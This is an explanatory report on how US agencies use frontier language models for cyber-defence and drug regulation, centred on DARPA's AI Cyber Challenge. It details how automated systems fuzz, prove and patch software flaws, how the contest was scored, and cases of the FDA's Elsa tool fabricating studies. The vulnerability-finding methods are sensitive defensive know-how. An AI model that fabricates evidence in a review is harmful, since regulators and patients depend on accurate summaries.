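# Frontier language models in government cyber-defence and health research programmes, and how far they can be relied on

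## What are these programmes, and what has to be assured?

Since 2023, United States government agencies have used general-purpose language models to help defend computer systems and to help develop and regulate medicines. In cyber-defence, the models search code for flaws and write repairs. In health, they summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and search the files that companies submit to regulators. A newer health programme, ADVOCATE, is meant to produce a clinical AI agent. Most of the public record comes from the United States, and most of the models are commercial products that agencies rent rather than build.

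Errors can do serious harm in both fields. A faulty software fix can leave a hospital's records exposed, and an invented study can end up in a drug review. An agency therefore needs assurance, meaning evidence from tests, checks and oversight that a system does what people rely on it to do and stays within its limits.

### Language models, agents and software flaws

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text, including program code, to predict how a text continues. Its developer then trains it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The model answers a question one fragment at a time, and each fragment is a likely continuation of everything before it. This process does not itself check the answer against the world, so a model can produce hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, such as a description of an invented study.

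A language model can also give different answers to the same question. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, classes generative AI as nondeterministic for this reason. One successful trial is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for a language model than for a conventional program with fixed rules.

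An agent is a language model that plans and takes actions with tools, such as running code or querying a database. The model proposes a step, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes agents similarly in announcing its own, but adds that they have built-in guidelines, including human oversight. This is true of only some agents. FDA staff can choose whether to use the agency's agents, whereas the competition described below required systems that ran for days without human help.

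A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to make software do something it should not, such as release patient records. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers did not know about when someone found it. A patch is a change to the code meant to remove the flaw. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of that competition, defines a patch as a fix that resolves the vulnerability while preserving functionality. The definition includes preserving functionality because deleting a faulty feature would also remove its flaw.

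A security team and a drug reviewer can use the same product because much of their work is alike. Both read long technical documents, notice where passages conflict, and write something exact at the end, often in code. A general-purpose model is one that isn't trained for any single job, and a frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. Anthropic sells a frontier model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, to vetted cyber-defenders and vetted life scientists. It scored 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, a test named after the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and 85.1% on a test of designing proteins that bind to a target. Neither score measures work on an agency's own code or files. Fable 5.2, the version for general release, is the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas.

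A purpose-built system, by contrast, exists for one task, such as searching code for a fixed list of known mistakes. Agencies often get a mixture, with a general-purpose model inside purpose-built software. Trail of Bits, a security company that came second in the competition, broke the job into fixed steps and used language models only where traditional tools fell short, according to Zhang and colleagues. The FDA's staff assistant, Elsa, is also a mixture. The agency moved it from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini but kept the name, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026). Results from testing Elsa on one model do not automatically hold when it runs on another.

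### The agencies and the developers

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the Pentagon's research arm. DARPA says its mission is to develop breakthrough technologies for national security. Its budget for fiscal year 2026 was $4.3 billion. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) does similar work for medicine. The Register describes it as an independent research entity within the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research organisation.

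The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is "the operational lead for federal cybersecurity", according to a government directory entry titled *CISA*. The agency also coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether drugs, vaccines and medical devices may go on sale. It also oversees tobacco products and most of the food supply. Like NIH, it is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

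Four companies appear throughout this report. Anthropic makes the Claude models, including Mythos; OpenAI makes ChatGPT; Google makes Gemini; and Microsoft supplies both cloud computing and models. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for using their models in the competition's final, and that Microsoft gave expert advice. The suppliers therefore partly funded the contest, although the organisers kept control of the scoring.

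### Why hospitals appear in a software-security programme

Hospitals write little of the software they run. Much of it contains open-source components, which are code that anyone may read, reuse and change. The same component can be used in a hospital, a bank and a power station, so a flaw in it affects all three. Fixing the flaw in the original component protects organisations that could not have found it themselves. Sabin, in *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*, counts rural hospitals among those that often lack the time, money and staff to improve their defences.

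ARPA-H joined DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in March 2024 to make sure that the competition covered health care. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, the agency committed $20 million to prizes and to moving the teams' technology into real use. In an announcement by DARPA (2024), Renee Wegrzyn, then ARPA-H's director, pointed to recent attacks on health systems and said that off-the-shelf tools "aren't cutting it". ExecutiveGov reported that ARPA-H would also look for ways to bring the technology into hospital IT, biotech equipment and medical devices.

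The medical argument concerns ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's data until it pays. A hospital that loses its systems diverts patients to neighbouring hospitals, where care gets worse. ARPA-H says such attacks on US health care grew by 300% over a decade, and lists an 81% increase in cardiac arrest cases among the consequences. It does not state how many hospitals the second figure covers, so the figure is better evidence that attacks harm patients than of how many patients they harm.

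The competition's final included three health projects: dcm4che and Dicoogle, which handle medical images, and healthcare-data-harmonization, which converts health records between formats. The organisers planted flaws in most of the competition's software and measured success by how many the teams found and repaired. Zhang and colleagues list no planted flaws in these three projects, so the headline success rates come entirely from other code. Some of that code, such as the data-transfer tool curl, is general enough to be used in hospital systems too.

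A patch doesn't protect anyone until a hospital installs it, and a hospital cannot simply restart an infusion pump. A separate ARPA-H programme, UPGRADE, aims to get from detecting a flaw in a medical device to safely installing a patch within days.

### Three kinds of use

Agencies use the models on their own computer systems, in research they fund or run as a competition, and in tools that help staff read agency data. Different people are responsible for checking the output in each case.

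In a competition, the organisers check the results. The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, asked teams to build systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws themselves, so they had something close to an answer key, and they tested each patch against inputs from every team that had triggered the flaw. Teams lost points for wrong answers, but these did no harm outside the contest. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The answer key didn't cover these, so the organisers turned to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software to judge the reports and decide on the repairs.

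When an agency runs a model on its own systems, it has no complete list of the real flaws to check the model's findings against. CISA is using Mythos to scan government code for flaws, according to three unnamed people in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026), a Reuters story. The agency's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which carries out security assessments and hacking exercises across government, is doing the work. Two of the sources said the scans had found a large number of vulnerabilities, but Reuters could not establish how much code the team had covered or how serious the flaws were.

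A large number of reported flaws is hard to interpret on its own. Someone has to reproduce each flaw before it counts as real, and the list does not show how many flaws the model missed. The agency that runs the scan has to arrange that confirmation with the code's owner, and CISA has not described how it does so.

Even less is public about the NSA. In April 2026 Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported from two sources that the agency was using Mythos, but that it was unclear how. Insurance Journal relays a later *New York Times* report that NSA analysts had tested Mythos in classified settings and were impressed. Outsiders cannot weigh that impression because they don't know what tasks the model was given or where it failed.

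With a staff tool, the person using it does the checking. The FDA launched Elsa in June 2025 to summarise reports of side effects, compare labels, review trial protocols and pick out sites for inspection. Within months, more than 70% of staff were using it, by the agency's internal count. With Elsa 4.0, in May 2026, the FDA began connecting the tool to a new platform that merges more than 40 data sources and systems, so that staff no longer have to upload each document by hand. The FDA says human experts verify "all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation", but gives no figure for how many errors this catches. According to Athni, the first version of Elsa fabricated studies and misrepresented real research.

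### What has to be assured

One thing to be assured is that the output is correct. A model that searches for flaws can report one that does not exist or miss one that does, and a model that summarises evidence can invent a study or leave one out. A count of confirmed successes does not measure omissions. There is no standard test that would establish in advance whether a model's output will be correct. GAO found no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reached the same conclusion and added that generative systems come without clear guarantees of behaviour. An agency therefore has to test a model on the agency's own task. GAO's policy options include validating the output of AI security tools before and during deployment.

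A model can produce findings faster than people can confirm them, and a rule that experts verify everything works only if enough experts have time to do it. HHS dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some of them the next month. Athni worries that cuts of this kind could leave the agency without enough people to check Elsa's output. The merged data platform makes checking more important, because an error in one retrieval can now affect more of a review.

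Programmes need assurance that a system will stay within its task, especially if it is an agent. A chatbot that misunderstands its instructions produces bad text, but an agent with permission to change files or accounts can do damage before anyone reads its output. GAO's non-binding options for policymakers include requiring human authorisation for consequential actions that an AI system initiates, and restricting the use of autonomous, nondeterministic systems in consequential functions until they are certified.

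An agency that uses a commercial model has to know what data the supplier can see, what it keeps and whether it trains future models on that data. The FDA states that Elsa does not train on what staff enter or companies submit, and that it runs in a cloud environment authorised at the High level of FedRAMP, the government's security scheme for cloud services. In NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, an FDA reviewer said that the agency had not wanted Anthropic's engineers to see its files, and that this made the early Elsa less useful. By default, Anthropic keeps what customers send to its Mythos models, and the models' responses, for 30 days to monitor for misuse, with exceptions for some customers.

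These programmes need assurance that the model they use will remain available. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as PBS News reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). The company had refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. HHS then told its employees by email that they could no longer log in to Claude "as of today". One FDA employee said in NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* that the decision would wipe out 18 months of work. An HHS spokesperson confirmed in Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* that ChatGPT and Gemini remained available.

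Another interruption arose separately from that dispute over safeguards. When Anthropic released the first public version of Fable, the White House demanded that the company bar foreigners from running the model, which led to a worldwide shutdown that ended around the start of July 2026. GAO's remedy for critical security functions is a fallback chosen in advance, such as rule-based tools or manual procedures. A manual fallback requires people who can still do the work by hand, and Athni warns that reviewers who rely on Elsa for analysis may gradually lose that skill.

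## How did the AI Cyber Challenge put language models to the test?

The AI Cyber Challenge tested whether software could, without human help, find a flaw in a large program, prove that the flaw was real and repair it. DARPA calls software built for this job a cyber reasoning system.

The agency had run an earlier contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. In that contest, automatic systems attacked and defended specially made programs in compiled form, which machines can run but people can barely read. In the AI Cyber Challenge, opponents no longer attacked each other. According to Zhang and colleagues, teams worked on the readable source code of real open-source projects and had language models, which were not available to the earlier contestants. The two contests set such different tasks that their results cannot be compared directly.

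### From 42 teams to a final without people

Forty-two teams competed for seven places in the final. At the semifinal in August 2024, DARPA (2024) ran nearly 40 systems on identical versions of five well-known programs: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, the automation server Jenkins and the document reader Apache Tika. Together the systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws and repaired 15. They also found one real bug, in SQLite3. The seven best teams received $2 million each and a year to improve their systems.

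The semifinal exposed problems in the test as well as in the systems. A team could submit a patch only for a flaw that its own system had proved, so a system that was good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them had little chance to show its repair skills. The organisers also had to do a lot of engineering to prepare each program. For the final, they accepted patches without a proof from the same team and built the tasks on OSS-Fuzz, a Google project with ready-made tools for testing open-source software. They then held three unscored practice rounds in spring 2025, which Zhang and colleagues credit with preventing failures in the final.

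The scored round lasted about 143 hours, or nearly six days. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), and the organisers cut off each team's access to its own system when the round opened. Each system had a budget of $85,000 for Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50,000 for commercial language models. It ran on an isolated network with access to the competition's server, the approved model services and the files needed to build the programs, but it could not search the web.

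Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $50,000 in model credits to every team. The combined $150,000 was three times what a team could spend on models in the scored round, and DARPA describes the donations as support for developing the systems. The three companies also gave technical support and some smaller credits for the semifinal, and Microsoft supplied cloud computing for that round.

Most teams mixed models from several suppliers, so the contest did not compare one company's model with another's. About 94% of the money spent on models in the final went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The most heavily used models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies have since released much more capable models, so the results reflect what systems built on mid-2025 models could do.

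### How the organisers built the test

The scored tasks came from 24 open-source projects, 14 written in the programming language C and 10 in Java. The smallest, an image library called libexif, had about 16,000 lines of code, and the largest, the network analyser Wireshark, had 4.9 million. In 32 of the 48 scored tasks, the system received a recent change to the code and had six hours to find flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. In the other 16, it had twelve hours to search a whole program.

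The organisers wrote most of the 63 planted flaws by hand and modelled them on past flaws. They did this because a language model's training data may already include a published flaw and its repair, in which case the model may only be reproducing the known repair. A few of the 63 were real flaws that the organisers had found while preparing the tasks or had taken from unreported OSS-Fuzz findings.

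Because the contest planted flaws in public software, a system could look for them by comparing the contest's version with the original. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) banned this, along with models trained to work as a lookup table of projects and their flaws.

Seven of the 24 projects, including the three health projects, contained no planted flaws, so a system could score on them only by finding a real one. The systems found one real flaw in the health projects, a crash in healthcare-data-harmonization. ARPA-H says the teams showed that autonomous systems can "secure the open-source software that underpins America’s health care infrastructure", but that crash is the only evidence from software written specifically for health care.

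The contest also counted a flaw only if an input could crash the program through a harness, a small program that feeds inputs to one part of a larger one. Checking tools turned some silent errors into crashes, but a login page that admitted the wrong user without crashing would not have counted. The organisers supplied harnesses for every scored task and did not score five other tasks that had none. The results therefore apply to code that people had already prepared for automatic testing, which may not be true of an agency's own code.

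### How the scoring worked

A system could earn points in four ways. A proof of vulnerability, meaning an input that reliably triggers the flaw, earned 1 to 2 points, and a working patch earned 3 to 6. The organisers also sent out 13 bug reports, five of them false, and correctly judging whether a report was true earned 0.5 to 1 point. Finally, a system could link a proof, a patch and a report on the same flaw in a bundle, which could add or subtract points.

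Patches earned the most points because a repair helps a maintainer more than proof of a bug does. To count, a patch had to stop every team's crashing inputs and leave the program passing its functional tests. According to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025), this rewarded repairs to the root cause over filters that block one particular input. Some incorrect patches still passed all the automatic checks.

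Speed mattered too. DARPA multiplied the full value of a proof, patch or verdict by a time factor:

time factor = 0.5 + (time remaining ÷ (2 × total time))

A submission earned full value if made immediately and half if made at the last minute. A correct bundle earned half the combined value of its proof and patch, plus up to 3 points for linking them to the right report.

A system that handles one flaw perfectly and immediately earns 2 points for the proof, 6 for the patch and 1 for judging the report correctly. The bundle adds 7 points (half of the 8 for the proof and patch, plus 3), bringing the total to 16. If everything except the bundle arrives halfway through the task, the proof earns 1.5 points, the patch 4.5, the judgement of the report 0.75 and the bundle 6, for a total of 12.75.

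If the system does the same work immediately but bundles the proof and patch with a report about a different flaw, the 3 points for the report disappear and the remaining 4 are subtracted instead of added, so the total falls from 16 to 5. Zhang and colleagues give the range for a bundle as minus 7 to plus 7, but under the formula in DARPA's guide a wrong bundle can lose at most 4 points.

DARPA then multiplied the score for each task by an accuracy multiplier:

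accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)^4

Here r is the share of the system's submissions on that task that were accurate. In the wrong-bundle example, three of the four submissions were accurate, so the multiplier is 0.996 and the final score is 4.98.

The multiplier reduced scores very little until accuracy became poor. The loss was negligible at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50% and 13% at 40%. A system with one good proof, worth 2 points, could therefore add a patch that was little more than a guess. A failed patch would lower the score to 1.88, while a working one could raise it to as much as 8 before any bundle. Repeated guessing risked a larger penalty, and ten failed patches alongside the same proof would have cut the 2 points to about 0.6.

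These rules suited a contest meant to encourage experiment, but they do not reflect the work that errors create for a maintainer, who has to read every wrong patch. A maintainer would be unlikely to consider a tool that is wrong half the time only 6% worse than a perfect one. DARPA did not count duplicate proofs against a team's accuracy. It also did not count patches that built properly but failed the functional tests, because programmers normally revise a patch after a failed test.

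### What the systems found and repaired

The seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. Published percentages differ because DARPA changed the total number of planted flaws. Programme manager Andrew Carney's slides from the August 2025 award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, give a total of 70, which makes 77% found and 61% repaired. CyberScoop and others reported those figures. After a further review, DARPA corrected the total to 63, which raises the rates to 86% and 68%. Zhang and colleagues also count 63.

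DARPA's corrected announcement still wrongly gives 68% as the share of identified vulnerabilities that the teams' systems repaired. That figure is the share of all planted vulnerabilities that they repaired. The systems repaired 80% of the 54 they found.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
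| Repaired, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

Most of the improvement came from finding more flaws. It is hard to know how much was due to better systems, because the programs, rules, budgets and available models had all changed, and the weaker teams were no longer competing.

The totals also combine the work of seven systems, so they overstate what a buyer of one system would get. Team Atlanta, the winner, had 43 proofs and 31 patches accepted, while Trail of Bits, in second place, had 28 and 19.

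The contest had no control group to show how many flaws the teams would have found without language models, but Zhang and colleagues later made a rough comparison. They used fuzzing without help from a language model. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs to see which make it fail. Under laboratory conditions, it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, or just over half. The competitors found 22 that it had missed, about a third of the total, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this advantage largely to language models.

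The systems did less well at judging other people's bug reports. Two teams judged all 13 reports and got 10 and 9 right, while calling every report genuine would have scored 8. With so few reports, the results are weak evidence that the systems could distinguish true reports from false ones.

There are also two counts of the real flaws the systems found. DARPA announced 18, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs, along with 11 patches, which CyberScoop noted were all for Java. One of the C flaws was in the Linux component systemd, whose maintainers had found and fixed it in parallel. Zhang and colleagues, who later worked from the organisers' full database, list 25 distinct flaws in ten projects and report that 12 of the flaws were patched.

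The numbers may differ because of later analysis or because of different ways of deciding when two crashes have the same cause. Neither number measures severity. Many entries on the longer list are crashes in which a program ran out of memory or overflowed the space reserved for tracking function calls. These crashes can take a service offline but do not necessarily let an attacker in.

### What it cost

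DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per competition task and compared this with bug bounties, the rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Carney's slides define the figure more precisely as the cost of one successful proof, patch, report verdict or bundle. Finding and repairing a flaw could involve all four, so the figure does not represent the cost of the whole process. Bounties also normally pay for real, previously unreported flaws, whereas most of the contest's successes involved planted flaws.

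The figure of $152 per success is hard to reproduce. The teams spent $359,000 in the final, which would pay for about 2,360 successes at that rate. The accuracy figures in Zhang and colleagues' study imply only about 430 accurate submissions, or roughly $830 each. Duplicates might explain the gap, since the study excludes them and one team, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

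The total works out at about $8,300 for each of the 43 repaired flaws. This exaggerates the cost for a single user, because seven systems did the same work in parallel. Team Atlanta spent about $3,300 for each accepted patch, Trail of Bits about $2,100 and Theori, which came third, about $1,600. These amounts also cover all of each system's work to find flaws and prove they were real.

Language models accounted for $82,000, less than a quarter of the spending, and ordinary cloud computing for the rest. The figures exclude the teams' two years of work, the $100,000 each team could spend on cloud computing during development, and the prizes, which DARPA put at $29.5 million in total. They also exclude the organisers' work preparing the programs and the time maintainers spend checking a report before accepting it. The $152 is best read as the running cost of a finished system on prepared code.

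### Why reliability decided the ranking

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits. Its system was one of the strong ones early in the round, and it kept scoring to the end.

| Team | Final score | Accurate submissions | Points lost to inaccuracy | Spending in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 91% | 0.4 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 89% | 0.6 | $39,600 |
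| Theori | 210.7 | 44% | 16.3 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54% | 13.5 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 95% | 0.1 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 89% | 0.3 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 43% | 1.1 | $7,800 |

The organisers released the tasks in seven phases. Trail of Bits stopped making progress after the third and Theori after the fourth. Zhang and colleagues think the most likely cause is Wireshark, which appeared in the third phase. Preparing it for testing produced about a terabyte of files, enough to crash a system that did not manage its disk space carefully. The researchers present this as a hypothesis because the teams had uploaded only some of their activity logs.

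Other failures were just as mundane. Lacrosse stopped working after its central scheduler ran out of memory. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how it submitted its work, although it had earned more for proofs than any team except Team Atlanta. Shellphish set its language model budget incorrectly. Nobody could log in to correct these faults, so one that an engineer might have fixed in minutes could last for days.

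Theori came third rather than second because of inaccurate submissions, and so won $1.5 million instead of $3 million. Before the accuracy multiplier it had about 227 points against 220 for Trail of Bits, but the multiplier reduced its score by 16.3, leaving it 8.7 points behind. Fewer than a third of its patches were accurate, and the inaccurate ones came mostly in bursts on a few tasks. Unlike Trail of Bits, Shellphish and Team Atlanta, Theori also submitted patches for suspected flaws that it had not managed to trigger.

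Opinions differ on how much strategy of this kind mattered. The day before the results came out, Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) called the teams' tolerance of risk and grasp of the scoring "likely the most critical factor" in the ranking. The scores support this for second and third place but not for first, because Team Atlanta won by 173 points and the accuracy penalties of all seven teams add up to only about 32. Team Atlanta wrote that success had required "extreme engineering reliability alongside novel approaches".

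Zhang and colleagues agree that stability explains most of the gap in scores. Their study's authors include members of Team Atlanta, which won the contest, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped to organise it, so the study is not an outside review. It does still report the winner's failures. Team Atlanta's system did no useful work on any of the tasks based on Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, but it kept sending routine signals that it was running, so an operator watching only those signals would have thought it was working.

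The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which team had the best method for finding or repairing flaws. A low score could come from a weak method, a crashed server or a cautious strategy, and the surviving logs do not show which. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably throughout.

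## How does an automated system use a language model to find and fix a flaw?

In a cyber reasoning system, a language model might point to a suspicious function, write an input that should make it crash, or write a repair. Ordinary software then tests the model's proposal by building the program, running it and recording the result. According to *OSS-CRS* (2026), a paper about reusing the contest's systems, most security tools handle only one of these stages, and few connect them all from discovery to a tested repair.

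The seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge used models available by mid-2025. Their systems differed a lot in design, but all had to complete the same basic steps. One flaw that the organisers planted in systemd, a program that manages background services on Linux computers, caused trouble at several of these steps. The flaw is a dangling pointer, a stored memory address that no longer leads to valid data.

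### Building the program

The system receives the program's source code, build instructions and harnesses, plus the changed lines if the task is about a recent change. Ordinary software then compiles several versions of the program. Some contain sanitizers, which are checks that stop the program when it does something unsafe, such as writing outside the memory reserved for it. Others record which lines of code run, or include a patch to be tested.

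This step often failed on unusual projects, and no team tried using a language model to adapt to them. The image library libavif starts its fuzzer in a non-standard way. PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, comes with its own copy of the fuzzing tool, which replaced the copy the contest systems had installed. Zhang and colleagues, who examined the code of all seven systems, found that such differences could stop a system before it started searching.

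### Fuzzing with better inputs

A fuzzer starts with example inputs, makes random changes to them and runs each result through a harness. If a changed input causes a new part of the program to run, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for more changes. If an input crashes the program, the fuzzer saves it as a possible proof of vulnerability. A fuzzer can run for hours on many processors. Fuzzing requires little knowledge of the code, but random changes seldom produce something as structured as a valid spreadsheet, so code that runs only on valid spreadsheets may go untested.

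Six of the seven teams used a language model to write better inputs for the fuzzer. The model either reads the harness's code to work out what kind of input the harness expects, or receives a record of the code that the fuzzer has not reached and tries to write an input that reaches it. The teams generally had the model write a short Python program that produces the input, because such a program can use existing libraries to build complex formats such as a valid zip file. Ordinary software runs the program and passes the result to the fuzzer. A bad program does little harm, since the fuzzer discards inputs that reach no new code. Theori (2025) reports that its agent commonly reached new code even when a good collection of example inputs had stopped making progress.

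The system then has to rerun a crashing input to confirm the crash. The systemd flaw caused a problem because the program crashed only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems ran it once, detected no crash and discarded a valid proof of the flaw.

A single flaw can produce thousands of crashes. To avoid submitting the same finding repeatedly, the systems compared stack traces, which list the functions that were active when the program crashed. Two systems also used a language model to decide whether crashes triggered in different ways had the same underlying flaw.

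### Listing suspects and proving them

A system can also start from the code and look for mistakes in it. For example, Theori wanted its system, RoboDuck, to produce proofs without any fuzzing. RoboDuck listed suspected flaws using language models and Infer, a tool that analyses code without running it. Infer reports operations that it cannot prove safe, and about 99.9% of its reports in RoboDuck were false alarms. The models received either one function or several related files at a time and named possible flaws in a single answer. Theori considered it impractical to let agents explore whole programs of this size. When the task involved a recent change, an agent could concentrate on the changed code and raised far fewer false alarms.

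RoboDuck then filtered the list in two stages. In the first, a model labelled each report "likely" or "unlikely" to be real, and the system turned the probabilities of those two words into a score between 0 and 1. This cost about a tenth of a cent per report. In the second, an agent that could search the source code examined the top 20% of reports, at about 50 cents each. For 10,000 reports, the scoring would cost $10 and the agent's examination $1,000, compared with $5,000 for the agent to examine everything. However, the agent never examines a real flaw that scores outside the top 20%. Some limit is still necessary, because a single run without budget controls costs more than $1,000 an hour, according to *OSS-CRS*.

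The remaining reports went to an agent that tried to build a proof. RoboDuck first wrote an encoder, a Python function that turns meaningful values, such as a user name, into the bytes that the harness requires. It tested this separately and saved it for later attempts. The proof agent then chose values, ran the program, asked a debugging agent what had happened and tried again. Three models worked on each proof in parallel, and the system stopped the other two when one succeeded. A proof had to crash the program, so a model's confident but mistaken explanation did not count.

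Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) publishes logs of this process from practice rounds. In one round, the organisers hid a backdoor in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP and scrambled the code to make it hard to understand. A model still recognised it as a backdoor. Scoring the report cost $0.004, and a closer examination, which cost about $0.80, described the conditions for reaching the code. The proof agent then crashed the program. In another log, RoboDuck spent 40 minutes and $4.25 proving a real FreeRDP flaw that many hours of fuzzing had missed.

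Theori selected these logs, so they are not typical. RoboDuck had spotted the real FreeRDP flaw in several test runs but rarely managed to trigger it. A test on Apache Tika cost hundreds of dollars, and some of the attempts targeted false alarms. Zhang and colleagues found that five of the seven systems had agents that used language models to create proofs directly, although Theori wrote that no other team had done this.

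The two ways of finding flaws worked well together. Five systems gave the fuzzer the inputs that their models had written, including failed ones, because a small random change might make a failed input work. Theori's fuzzer sometimes crashed the program with one of these inputs before the agent did. Three systems also gave their models information about which code the fuzzer had reached and, in some cases, an input that reached the suspicious line without triggering the flaw.

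### Writing and testing a repair

To write a patch, the model received the crash report and could search the source code. Some systems also gave it the crashing input or let it use a debugger. All seven systems repeated the same basic cycle of writing a patch, testing it and using any failure to write another.

Four teams added a separate step for finding the root cause, because a program can crash far from the original mistake. Their agents traced the problem back through the code, and three of the four systems compared several proofs of the same flaw. However, Team Atlanta's *Vincent, One Puzzle for Our Ensemble Toward High-quality Patches* describes models that reasoned correctly about a flaw but still wrote the wrong patch.

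The systemd flaw required this kind of tracing. The mistake was in a shared memory-handling function, but the crash happened in code that used the function. When Zhang and colleagues gave the flaw to two patching agents in the laboratory, the agents patched the code that crashed and left the shared function faulty. One patch removed an instruction that released memory, which created a memory leak. At least one finalist in the contest repaired the flaw correctly.

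Even putting a patch in the right place can be difficult. Programmers usually exchange changes as a diff, a list of lines to remove and add, but models often get the line numbers wrong. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that patches are better when the model writes the new code and ordinary software produces the diff. RoboDuck let its models write diffs, then searched for the closest matching code. In one log, this failed repeatedly because the web server Nginx contained several similar passages, and the agent succeeded only after splitting the change into four patches.

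Ordinary software applies the patch to a copy of the program, rebuilds it, replays the proof and runs the project's own tests. If any step fails, the software sends the error messages back to the model. Six teams ran the project's tests, while 42-b3yond-6ug skipped them. Two teams also briefly fuzzed some patched programs to see whether the flaw could still cause a crash.

RoboDuck saved time by starting on a patch before it had a proof of the flaw. In a practice round with the database SQLite, its first patch turned out to be incomplete when the proof arrived, so the system tried again with the proof as a test. Other systems ran out of time, including Team Atlanta's Atlantis, which allowed 30 minutes to repair each flaw but needed most of that to build Wireshark. Later, in the laboratory, one of Atlantis's agents repaired a Wireshark flaw that the full system had failed to repair in the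 contest.

DARPA's Andrew Carney suggested in The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) that finding a flaw may help a system repair it. This has some support, since the finalists repaired 16 planted flaws that the two laboratory agents could not, even though those agents had the organisers' proofs. But the finalists also used more agents and more tests, which may explain the difference just as well.

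### Judging reports and grouping findings

The systems also had to decide whether bug reports from outside were true. Atlantis and Trail of Bits' Buttercup accepted a report only if it matched a crash they had already produced. A match was strong evidence that a report was true, but this method gave them no way to reject false reports. Buttercup judged only one of the 13 reports. Atlantis judged eight and wrongly matched its crashes to two false reports. Shellphish, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse asked a language model to judge each report from the code, so they could also reject reports. RoboDuck compared each report with its own list of suspected flaws and could change its answer when it found new evidence.

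Grouping a proof with its patch was easier, because a system normally wrote the patch in response to a particular proof. Of the 99 groups the finalists submitted, 91 were correct. Only one of the other eight joined findings that did not match, and the remaining seven failed because the patch was bad.

Four teams also looked for the smallest set of patches that would stop all known crashes, since one patch can stop many of them. Shellphish waited at least an hour before submitting to have more patches to choose from, while Atlantis and Buttercup submitted immediately and risked finding a better combination later.

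### Three ways to organise the work

Team Atlanta built Atlantis to use many methods at once. Besides ordinary fuzzing and language models, it used fuzzers that target a chosen part of the program and tools that calculate which input would make the program take a particular path. Eight patching agents worked in different ways, and Atlantis stopped when any of them produced a patch that passed its tests. It also ran a small open model, which the team had trained to choose the code that a patching agent needed.

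Team Atlanta saw the variation between models' answers as an advantage, because software could test several attempts and keep one that worked. The team still concluded that AI was not enough without traditional program analysis. The system also took a lot of computing power. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for about 1,500 processor cores for each whole-program task and 3,000 for each task involving a recent change.

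Trail of Bits took a more restrained approach with Buttercup, dividing the work into small, fixed steps that its engineers expected mid-priced models to handle without expensive reasoning models. To repair a flaw, one agent looked for the cause, another planned the change, a third wrote it and a fourth reviewed failures. Buttercup made no separate list of suspected flaws, and its proof-writing agent decided what to pursue.

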